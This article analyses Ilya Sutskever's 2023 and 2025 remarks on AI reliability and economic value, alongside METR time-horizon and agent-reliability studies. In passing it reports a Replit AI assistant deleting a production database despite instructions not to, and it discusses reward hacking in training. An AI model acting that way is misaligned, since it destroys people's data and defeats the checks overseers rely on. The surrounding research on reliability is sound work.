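# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 remark that unreliability could limit AI's economic value

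## What Sutskever said in March 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist in the spring of 2023. That March, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to suppose that large language models had created little economic value by 2030, and to say why. (A large language model, like the one ChatGPT runs on, is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from large amounts of text.) Sutskever answered "reliability", but said twice that he did not expect that outcome. Reliability here means how far people can trust a model's output without checking it.

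Sutskever was born in Russia, grew up in Israel and studied at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. His work on AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, helped set off the deep learning boom. He joined Google in 2013 and left in 2015 for the new company OpenAI, where he led research and helped design the GPT models, according to the introduction to a talk he gave at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). He was chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he returned to Patel's podcast and puzzled over why models do well on tests but have little economic effect, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025).

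The first interview came out on 27 March 2023 and runs 47 minutes, according to its episode page, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2023). OpenAI had released GPT-4, its newest model, on 14 March (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). Neither man mentions GPT-4 in the conversation, so they may have recorded it before the release.

GPT-4 was a good example of a skilled model that people could not fully trust. In its announcement, *GPT-4*, OpenAI reported that the model scored around the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where the previous model had scored around the bottom 10 percent. OpenAI also warned that GPT-4 "still is not fully reliable" because it sometimes made up facts and reasoned wrongly. It told users to take great care where the stakes were high, for instance by having a person review the output or by avoiding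 such uses altogether. According to the announcement, the model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right after the first stage of training. The later training that made it a usable assistant weakened that match, so users had less to go on in deciding which answers to check.

### The exchange

Patel opened by asking, "By 2030, what percent of GDP is AI?" Sutskever said it was very hard to answer. Patel pressed him for an over-under, a betting term for a figure that the outcome will land above or below, but Sutskever gave none. He said his "error bars are in log scale" and that he could imagine a huge percentage and also "a really disappointing small percentage".

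Error bars show how far off an estimate might be. On an ordinary scale, an estimate might be 5 percent, give or take two points. On a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty is a multiplier, so an estimate of 3 percent that could be off by a factor of ten either way ranges from 0.3 to 30 percent. These figures are only examples, since Sutskever gave no numbers.

Patel then took the low end and asked Sutskever to suppose that it was 2030 and the models had created "not that much economic value". He granted that Sutskever might find this unlikely and asked for his best explanation "right now" of how it could happen. Sutskever replied, "I really don't think that's a likely possibility", but said that if it did happen, his explanation would be reliability. He said people might turn out to need reliable models and not get them, or reliability might prove harder to achieve than OpenAI expected. He again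 said, "I really don't think that will be the case", but added that "if I had to pick one", it would be reliability.

He also explained that people would "still have to look over the answers and double-check everything", which "puts a damper on the economic value" the systems can produce. His concern was the labor of checking, which good answers need as well as bad ones when nobody can tell them apart in advance.

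Patel summarized the scenario by saying that the models would be technologically mature and only their reliability would be in question. Sutskever replied, "In some sense, not reliable means not technologically mature." On this view, a model that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten is not yet mature at drafting contracts.

Sutskever's wide error bars are in slight tension with his disclaimers. The natural reading is that he thought a tiny share of GDP was possible but improbable. He attached no probability to either end of the range, however, so readers can't tell from the interview how unlikely he considered the disappointing case.

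### What a share of GDP could mean

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the value of all the final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Neither man said what it would mean for AI to be a percentage of GDP, and the phrase can be read in at least three ways.

One way to estimate AI's share of GDP is to use the sales of AI companies. Later in the interview, Patel brought up OpenAI's projection of a billion dollars in revenue for 2024. That is equivalent to less than 0.004 percent of US GDP, which is well over $25 trillion. This ratio is not strictly a share of GDP, because GDP leaves out goods and services that firms use up in making other things. When a bank pays for a chatbot to answer its customers, statisticians count the banking service but don't count the chatbot separately.

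A second reading counts spending on building AI, meaning data centers, chips, and the power supply to run them. This spending enters GDP as investment in the year it happens, minus whatever the builder imports, whether or not the finished data center ever earns back its cost. A country could therefore show a large AI share of GDP during a construction boom while the models did little useful work.

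The phrase can also mean the extra output from using AI. If a lawyer with an AI system drafts two contracts in the time that one used to take, the second contract is the gain. This meaning is the closest to "economic value" and the hardest to measure, because it requires estimating what the economy would have produced without AI. Such gains come mainly from higher productivity, meaning output per hour worked.

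Sutskever's mechanism would most directly reduce the extra output, because people who are double-checking work cannot spend that time on anything else. It would also reduce AI companies' sales, though less directly, because customers pay less for work they have to go over again. It has no immediate effect on construction, which can grow quickly for years on the expectation that the models will improve. Patel's follow-up question about value "created by these LLMs" and Sutskever's phrase "real-world impact" both suggest that they had moved on to discussing the use of AI by the time the word "reliability" came up.

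### Reliability elsewhere in the interview

Sutskever had raised reliability himself shortly before the GDP question. Patel had asked how long a startup building on OpenAI's models would have before artificial general intelligence (AGI) made it redundant. AGI is, loosely, a system that can do most of the mental work people do. Sutskever hesitated to give a number, and said that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take. He kept himself grounded by thinking about self-driving cars. A Tesla looks as though it "does everything", he said, but "there is still a long way to go in terms of reliability", and OpenAI's models "might be in a similar place".

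Sutskever's comparison with self-driving cars was about the time left until AGI, and he hedged it, so it is not a forecast about GDP. But it fits a little awkwardly with his disclaimers. Self-driving cars were the standard example of a technology that impressed people early and then took years longer than its makers had promised. If language models were at a similar stage in 2023, a disappointing 2030 was a more serious possibility than he allowed when he said "I really don't think that will be the case."

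Patel asked whether the cost of running ever larger models would become prohibitive. Sutskever answered that this depended on what people got for the money. He said that someone who is happy to pay a lawyer $400 an hour would also pay $400 for "really reliable legal advice" from a neural network. This is the double-checking problem from the buyer's side, since advice that a lawyer must still check is worth much less than the lawyer's fee. Patel also asked what would stop AI companies from bidding each other's prices down to the cost of the computing. Sutskever said they would have to keep improving their models and make them "more reliable, more trustworthy, so you can trust their answers".

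Sutskever came closest to defining reliability when he was asked about emergent properties, which are abilities that appear in larger models without anyone having trained for them specifically. He most wanted to see reliability and controllability emerge. "Reliability means you can trust the model's output", he said, and controllability means that you can control the model. He hoped for such properties, saying it would be "very cool" if they did exist. He did not say he was confident that reliability would come with size, which would have given him a simple reason to dismiss the disappointing 2030, since companies were going to build larger models anyway. Elsewhere in the interview, he called it "extremely sensible" to rely on people to teach the models not to produce false things.

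### Forecast, explanation and bottleneck

Early in the interview, Sutskever told Patel that AI had already produced "a fair amount of economic value" in 2022 and that he expected the amount to grow every year until AGI. On his account, models were adding value while they were still unreliable. He seems to have meant that unreliability could reduce AI's economic value, not prevent it. It is therefore inaccurate to summarize his remark as saying that models must become reliable before they can add much to GDP.

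Sutskever predicted that AI would probably not disappoint by 2030, and he offered unreliability as an explanation only in case it did. Another shortened version of his remark, that unreliability is the main thing holding back AI's economic value, leaves out this condition.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Sutskever had put the chance of a disappointing 2030 at 10 percent. Suppose also that, if 2030 did disappoint, he gave unreliability a 40 percent chance of being the main cause and three other causes 20 percent each. Unreliability would then be his best explanation, because it would be twice as likely as any other single cause. But he would see only a 4 percent chance (0.10 × 0.40) that 2030 would disappoint mainly because of unreliability. Even if 2030 did disappoint, he would think there was a 60 percent chance that the main cause was something else.

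Testing the statements also requires different kinds of evidence. The forecast can be checked in 2030, to the extent that people agree on what counts as little value. The conditional answer can be tested directly only if AI's value turns out to be small, since that is the case Sutskever was asked to explain. The bottleneck claim is about the present, so researchers can test it now by asking whether more reliable models would add more value than, for example, cheaper models or companies reorganizing their work around AI. Evidence that unreliability limits AI's value today would make the conditional answer more plausible, but it would not show that Sutskever expected this limit to last.

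### What he said in other interviews that spring

Sutskever came much closer to the bottleneck claim in another conversation that month. On 15 March, the day after GPT-4's release, he spoke with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, in a talk that Nvidia showed at its developer conference. In the transcript edited by Thompson (2023), *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, he says that neural networks already have many capabilities but are "just not quite very reliable". He adds that one could say "reliability is currently the single biggest obstacle" to their being truly useful. When Huang asks about the next year or two, Sutskever says the biggest gains in usefulness would come from systems that people could trust and that would admit when they did not know something, "because right now that's really what stands in the way".

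His example was a summary of a long document. The summary is already useful, but a reader who can't be sure it includes every important detail has to go back to the document. This is another form of the double-checking discussed in the Patel interview.

This is a stronger statement than the 2023 answer to Patel because it is in the present tense and doesn't begin with "suppose". It is also narrower than the usual bottleneck claim, because Sutskever was talking about how useful the networks of March 2023 were and did not mention GDP. He softened it by saying "you could say" before the line about the biggest obstacle and by calling these problems "some of the bottlenecks" a few sentences later. Nvidia's own write-up, *AI Opener* (2023), quotes him as saying that "the frontier is in reliability" but omits the line about the biggest obstacle, so people who know the talk only from that page have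 seen a milder version.

Sutskever's optimism about reliability explains how the two March statements fit together. He told Huang that a little more research might bring higher reliability, that he expected to see a lot of progress on trust within two years, and that GPT-4's reliability had surprised even him. Someone who thinks the largest obstacle will soon shrink will doubt that AI will disappoint by 2030, but will name that same obstacle if pressed to assume that it does.

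He had explained the technical grounds for this optimism to Craig Smith, a former *New York Times* correspondent, shortly before GPT-4 came out. Smith's podcast, Eye on A.I. (2023), released the conversation on 15 March, and HackerNoon published an edited transcript as *An Interview With Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*. Smith had asked ChatGPT about himself, and its answer listed awards he had never won. Sutskever agreed that such fabrications, called hallucinations, greatly limit the models' usefulness. He proposed to address them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's outputs and further training steers the model toward those they approve of. He saw "quite a high chance" that this approach would deal with hallucinations completely, though he answered "let's find out" when he imagined someone asking whether the model would really learn.

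Sutskever did not discuss reliability in the Stanford talk, which the university put online on 26 April, but he did make a small observation about economic value. The host asked how ChatGPT had changed how teams worked inside OpenAI, whose staff knew the technology as well as anyone. Sutskever replied that "everyone is a little bit more productive" and that he had seen no dramatic change in how the teams worked together.

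## What Sutskever said in November 2025, and what had changed

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. The next month he announced a company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). Its one planned product is a safe superintelligence, meaning a safe AI far more capable than people. Sutskever was SSI's chief executive when he returned to the podcast. Patel published the transcript of that episode as *Ilya Sutskever* on 25 November 2025.

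Patel said it felt oddly normal that investment in AI had reached 1 percent of GDP, a figure that measures spending on building AI rather than gains from using it. Sutskever replied that so far people felt AI only through companies' announcements of huge sums, but he expected them to feel its impact strongly in time. Patel asked when, and remarked that "the models seem smarter than their economic impact would imply".

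Sutskever agreed, though he gave no date. He said models did well on hard evals, the standard tests developers use to score what a model can do, but the economic impact "seems to be dramatically behind". He called this "one of the very confusing things about the models right now".

His example came from vibe coding, in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and lets the model write it. The user finds a bug and asks for a fix. The model responds with an apology and a fix that introduces a second bug. When the user points that out, the model responds with another apology and brings back the first bug, and the two bugs can keep alternating. Sutskever said he was not sure how this was possible in a model that could also do such impressive things.

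The example also illustrates the time or money people spend checking whether an AI's output is right. The model sounds equally sure of each repair, so the user has to run the program every time to see whether it worked. But this is an anecdote, and Sutskever did not name a model or say how often the loop occurs.

### Training with the tests in mind

Sutskever's explanations depend on how developers train the models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word. He said developers hardly had to choose the text for this stage because they needed all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem, sometimes through many thousands of steps, and receives a score for its solution. Training then makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. Developers have to build the tasks and decide how to grade them, and Sutskever had heard that all the companies have teams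 producing new tasks.

Sutskever offered two possible explanations for the gap between models' eval results and their economic impact. The first, which he called "more whimsical", was that reinforcement learning makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so that they fail at basic things. The second was that developers want a new model to do well on evals, so they take inspiration from the evals when they design its training tasks, perhaps without meaning to. Patel liked the idea that the human researchers were the real reward hackers. Reward hacking normally means that a model finds a way to score well without doing what its trainers wanted.

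Sutskever's second explanation depends on his claim that the models don't generalize well enough, meaning they don't do well enough in situations unlike those in training. If they did, practicing for the evals would do little harm, because the skills would carry over to other work. He said later in the interview that more pre-training had made models better at everything, more or less uniformly. In that period, a higher eval score was a fair sign that a model had also improved at work nobody had tested. Reinforcement learning on selected tasks, by contrast, can raise the score without much improvement elsewhere.

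This account is plausible, but Sutskever offered it as conjecture and cited no measurements. He said that researchers do not yet understand what they mean by a disconnect between eval performance and real-world performance. He also looked for the cause only in the models. Companies can take years to reorganize their work around a new tool, so economic impact could trail test scores even if the models made no mistakes. Since he did not compare these causes, the exchange can't establish that unreliability is the main thing holding back AI's economic value.

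### The two students

Patel asked why a model that had become superhuman at coding competitions should not also have better judgment as a programmer. Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One wants to be the best competitive programmer, practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel chose the second.

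Sutskever said that models resemble the student who practiced for 10,000 hours, "but even more". Developers collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations, and train models on all of them. He argued that there is no particular reason for skill gained through that much preparation to extend to other things.

The comparison helps explain why evals can mislead. Few people can spend 10,000 hours on contest problems, so an employer can reasonably take a strong contest result as a sign of general programming ability. The same result is weaker evidence of that ability in a model that has practiced on nearly every known problem.

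But the comparison does not explain what the better student has. When Patel asked, Sutskever called it the "it" factor and recalled a fellow undergraduate who had it. Patel then suggested that pre-training might itself be like the 10,000 hours of practice, with so much material in it that models seem to generalize more than they do. Sutskever replied that when a model makes a mistake, the reason could be that its pre-training data happened to give less support on that point, but that it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on that data. This is even harder for users, who don't see the data.

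He was more definite later, when he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this the most fundamental problem. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may explain some of this, since human vision is very old, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever took people's ability and reliability in those fields as a sign that they simply learn better than models do.

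Teenage drivers also sense how well they are doing as they drive. The nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong without playing out the game. Sutskever expected value functions to make training more efficient, but thought developers could get the same results more slowly without them. He said he had opinions about what would improve generalization but declined to discuss them, because AI companies no longer share such ideas freely.

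### How the two interviews compare

In 2023, Patel asked Sutskever to imagine that AI had created little economic value by 2030, and Sutskever said he did not expect that outcome. In 2025, Patel said he thought AI's impact already fell short of what its test scores would lead people to expect, and Sutskever agreed that the gap was real and puzzling. His agreement does not mean that the 2023 scenario had come true, because AI could add a great deal to the economy and still fall short of those expectations.

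Sutskever had also begun to look for a cause. In 2023 he named untrustworthy output as the problem. In 2025 he asked why capable models make such odd mistakes, and looked for the reason in how they generalize. The two ideas could be connected. Suppose a model drafts ordinary contracts well and unusual ones badly. A lawyer who can't predict which contracts it will get wrong has to read every draft. Better generalization would reduce the errors in unusual contracts, and so reduce the need for checking.

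Unreliability and poor generalization are still distinct problems. A model can be unreliable even on a familiar subject, for example by inventing a fact about it. A model that generalized poorly could also be fairly trustworthy if it warned users whenever a task was beyond it. In 2023, Sutskever had hoped that models would learn to give such warnings.

Neither man brought up the 2023 answer, but Sutskever made two remarks that relate to it. While discussing how to build superintelligence and make it safe, he said that what AI companies were doing would "go some distance and then peter out", and that "a lot hinges on understanding reliable generalization". He suggested that an AI's fragile grasp of human values might be another instance of unreliable generalization. He also said that, to the people working on it, AI "doesn't feel powerful because of its mistakes", and predicted that companies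 would become much more careful about safety once it did feel powerful. Both remarks show that he was still thinking about errors, but neither was about GDP.

His view of the remedy changed most. In the spring of 2023 he thought there was a high chance that reinforcement learning from human feedback would get rid of hallucinations. By late 2025 he suspected that reinforcement learning was part of the problem. This is not a direct reversal, because the earlier method relies on people's judgments of a model's answers, while in 2025 he was talking about practice tasks with graded solutions. But he had also come to think that new ideas were necessary. He said that training at 100 times the current scale would make a difference but would not transform everything.

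A few days later, he softened the pessimistic side of this in a post on X. He wrote that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements and would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). He had said much the same in the interview, where he predicted that AI "will continue to improve" just after the line about petering out.

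### Growth, revenue and the 2023 answer

Sutskever was still optimistic about the economy. He believed that strong economic forces would spread AI through it and that very rapid growth was possible, but he was referring to AI that could learn new jobs quickly and that companies would deploy in large numbers. Even with such AI, he found the speed of growth hard to predict, because the world is big and different parts of it move at different speeds. He thought regulation might also slow growth, and that countries with friendlier rules would grow faster.

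Patel asked when a system would be able to learn as well as a person and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, or late 2030 to late 2045. He compared such a system to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn a profession on the job. Even the earliest date in this forecast is about the 2030 date in Patel's original question, so the value AI creates by then would depend mainly on improved versions of existing models, whose generalization Sutskever found so poor. He did not say whether this made a disappointing 2030 more likely.

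Patel asked whether companies that stalled because they stayed with existing methods would earn no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars. Sutskever answered that even stalled companies could make "a stupendous revenue", though maybe not profits, since they would all look very similar and would have to work hard to set themselves apart.

This is compatible with the 2023 answer if "economic value" means extra output per hour worked, because AI companies can earn the same revenue whether productivity rises a lot or a little. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 million workers each have an AI subscription costing $1,200 a year, for a total of $60 billion. The AI saves each worker two hours a week, and an hour of their time is worth $50. Over 48 working weeks, that saves $4,800 per worker, or $240 billion in all. If workers have to spend an hour and a half of those two hours checking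 the output, the saving falls by three quarters, to $1,200 per worker, or $60 billion in all, which just covers the subscriptions. The AI companies' revenue is the same in both cases.

Sutskever's November 2025 remark is harder to reconcile with a stronger reading of his 2023 answer, that unreliable models would be worth little to anyone. Customers who keep paying enormous sums presumably get something in return, or expect to. Sutskever evidently thought that models with a basic flaw could still sell very well. This agrees with his 2023 statement that AI was already producing value, and with his doubt that its economic value would be disappointing in 2030.

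His point about profits also relates to his 2023 view that AI companies would have to compete on trustworthiness. If every company stalls with the same flaw, none can charge more for being more trustworthy.

### Since the interview

Sutskever does not appear to have returned to reliability or economic impact in public since the end of November 2025. On 27 July 2026, Nvidia and his company, SSI, announced a partnership that would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. In the announcement by NVIDIA (2026), he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". He said this research focused on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. That fits his interest in why people learn better than models, but he gave no results.

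SSI had released no notable models or research papers by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecaster's review of the company's record, reported that it had still released no model, product or paper in autumn 2026. Outsiders therefore can't test whether SSI's work on generalization makes a model's output easier to trust.

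## How unreliability reduces value, and what tests of AI agents show

Several groups have measured the reliability of AI models sold by other companies. The following example uses invented figures for the double-checking that Sutskever described in 2023 to show what those measurements mean for economic value.

Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes. An AI drafts it in 2 minutes, and the draft is right with probability p. The person spends c minutes on a check that catches every error, and does the whole job by hand if the draft is wrong. The checking cost is c. On average, the job now takes

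2 + c + 60(1 − p) minutes.

If the AI is right nine times in ten and a check takes 10 minutes, each job takes 18 minutes on average, and the person can do more than three times as many jobs as without the AI. If a check takes 50 minutes, the average rises to 58 minutes, and the AI saves almost no time. Checks can take that long for work such as the document summaries Sutskever described to Jensen Huang.

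Checking the output limits how much time greater accuracy can save. With a 10-minute check, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 saves only another 5.4 minutes. Even a perfect AI would leave the average at 12 minutes with the check, compared with 2 minutes without it. The larger gain comes when people can trust the output without checking it, which is what Sutskever meant by reliability.

Skipping the check saves time on average only if the time lost to an undetected error is below 60 + c/(1 − p) minutes. With a 10-minute check, the limit is 160 minutes at p = 0.9 and 1,060 minutes, or nearly 18 hours, at p = 0.99. The loss from a mistake in an internal memo might be below both limits, but the loss from one in a contract could easily exceed them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained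 nonexistent references and a made-up court quotation.

An AI that could tell which of its drafts were doubtful would also save time. Suppose 10 of every 100 drafts are wrong, and the AI flags 20, including all 10 wrong ones. If the person checks only the flagged drafts, the average time per draft falls from 18 minutes to 10. That is less time than the person would spend with an AI that is right 99 percent of the time but whose every draft needs checking. Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behavior when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person.

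Real reviewers miss some errors, which makes the AI worth less than the formula implies, but they can often repair a bad draft in less than an hour, which makes the AI worth more.

### Errors in long tasks

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Small error rates can add up over those steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99 percent of the time, and a single failure ruins the task. If failures are independent, the agent completes the task only 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). At 99.9 percent per step, it completes the task 90 percent of the time. A gain in accuracy that barely matters for a single draft can therefore turn an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds.

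But failures often aren't independent. An agent that writes faulty code may run it, see the error message and fix the fault, so a wrong step doesn't necessarily ruin the task. Agents also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same random risk, far more of the tasks would have had mixed results.

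This pattern helps users who can learn which tasks an agent handles well, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to replace human reviewers with a second agent. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the two agents' error rates, because agents built on the same model often fail together. If the first agent errs 10 percent of the time and the second independently misses 10 percent of errors, only 1 percent of the output should contain an undetected error. In the worst case, the second agent misses all of the first agent's errors, and the figure stays at 10 percent.

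### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Most evals report how often a model succeeds, but users can't tell from that whether it will succeed on the same task tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure this and other aspects of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

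They used two evals. The first was GAIA, from which they took 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The agent talks to customers and can change their bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used only the remaining 26.

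Borrowing from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, they split reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve measures for them.

| Dimension | What a reliable agent does | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost | Five runs of every task |
| Robustness | Succeeds about as often when conditions change | Five rewordings of each task, tool failures injected with a probability of 20 percent, and changed data formats |
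| Predictability | Reports confidence that matches its results | A request after each task for the agent to rate its own confidence |
| Safety | Breaks few rules, and does little harm when it does | A language model's review of each run for violations and their severity |

To measure how consistent an agent's outcomes are, the researchers compute (2p̂ − 1)² for each task, where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, and average the results over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five has p̂ = 0.8 and scores 0.36 on that task, while one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails all five, because its outcomes are just as consistent.

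Running an agent on a task five times can reveal that it is erratic, but can't establish that it is safe to leave unchecked. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on each run would pass all five 59 percent of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. They left safety out so that a good average could not hide rare but serious harm. The overall score rose only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

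Consistency of outcomes was low for every model, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents handled failing tools well but were more sensitive to wording, so a request to "end my plan" might not get the same result as "cancel my subscription". The newest models were modestly better at handling differences in wording and broke far fewer rules. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

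Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success rate, improved noticeably. Discrimination, whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Discrimination matters more for deciding which answers to check. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user find the wrong answers.

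The models still gained significant value in those two years because their accuracy rose a lot. The researchers' measures don't capture that gain, since they were designed to be independent of accuracy. In the invented example with a 10-minute check, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the average time from 42 minutes to 18, even if the person still has to check every draft. The part of reliability that would let people stop checking improved slowly.

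The study also has limits, most of which Rabanser and colleagues point out. Its two evals cover a small part of what agents do, and the group tried only one software setup for each. A language model, which can make mistakes, judged the safety results. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, so users may see less consistency than the study found. The results don't cover models released after mid-2026.

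### How long a task an agent can finish

METR measures how AI models' reliability varies with the length of a task, defined as the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the AI takes. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and its 80 percent horizon is the length at which that chance is 80 percent. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

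*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent reliability and 25 minutes at 80 percent, a drop of more than four fifths. If every minute of work on every task carried the same risk of failure, the 80 percent horizon would have been about 44 minutes. It was shorter because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and some short ones were still too hard for the model.

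Even 80 percent is far below what most people would accept from work they don't check. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending a curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a rough estimate of about half a minute for its 99 percent horizon. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Giving an agent five-minute tasks instead of half-hour ones may therefore do little to make it more reliable.

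Both horizons have grown quickly. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January and found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR employee Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, and that its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours.

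METR reports very similar trends in the length of tasks agents can complete at 50 and 80 percent success rates, and expects the same at higher rates. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was about five and a half times its 80 percent horizon. If METR is right and horizons double every 4.3 months, the 80 percent horizon would grow that much in about 11 months. Agents would then succeed four times in five at tasks of a length they had previously completed half the time. This supports Sutskever's expectation that reliability would improve, though from a low starting point.

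The recent figures are much less certain than the trend. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

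### Results on real work

METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, since they are self-contained and a program can score them. When METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scores, the agents' performance dropped substantially.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new evals, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

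OpenAI has published data on its own researchers' use of agents in the first eight months of 2026. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In later results, covered in OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models.

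In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's horizons. Naam used a composite of eval scores to extrapolate an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons on real work of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour horizon, so part of the gap may come from Naam's extrapolation. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible.

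OpenAI's agents succeeded nearly half the time on tasks of two to four hours, but reached 80 percent only when tasks were as short as about 12 minutes. If the two figures count success in the same way, raising the success rate to 80 percent meant shortening the tasks roughly tenfold.

### Reviewed work and cheap checks

Coding assistants spread widely while they were still making many mistakes, which is the main objection to the claim that unreliability is the main limit on AI's economic value. Rabanser and colleagues explain that programmers review the code before it takes effect. When an agent acts without review, its errors take effect immediately. The researchers say that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.

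In the invented example, an AI that gets nine in ten drafts right more than triples a person's output when each check takes 10 minutes, so an unreliable assistant can be very valuable. But the time spent checking limits the person to five times their original speed, even if every draft is perfect. If nobody had to check the drafts, the person could work 30 times as fast.

An unattended agent could reach the higher figure, but the harm from its worst errors can far exceed an hour of rework. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, even though it had been instructed not to.

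Some work needs little human checking. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A mathematician still has to confirm that the theorem given to Lean is the intended one, but doesn't have to read the proof. This makes an AI usable even if it finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of ten. If each attempt takes two minutes, it needs 20 minutes on average, nearly all of it computer time, so its unreliability adds computing rather than labor. Software tests also reduce the need for human checking, but by less, since code can pass every test and still do the wrong thing.

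Automatic checks also help developers train better models. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can grade the answers, but it is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, as Newsroom America notes. Models therefore tend to improve fastest where their mistakes are easiest to catch. They are weaker at tasks where success depends on judgment, and people have to spend longer checking their work on those tasks.

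The bottleneck claim is therefore too broad to apply to all uses of AI. It is most plausible for work that takes nearly as long to check as to do, and for agents that act without review where mistakes are expensive. Tests of agents can't show how much of the economy consists of such work, or whether unreliability limits AI's economic value more than high prices or the slow reorganization of companies does.

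## What economic data and surveys show up to late 2026

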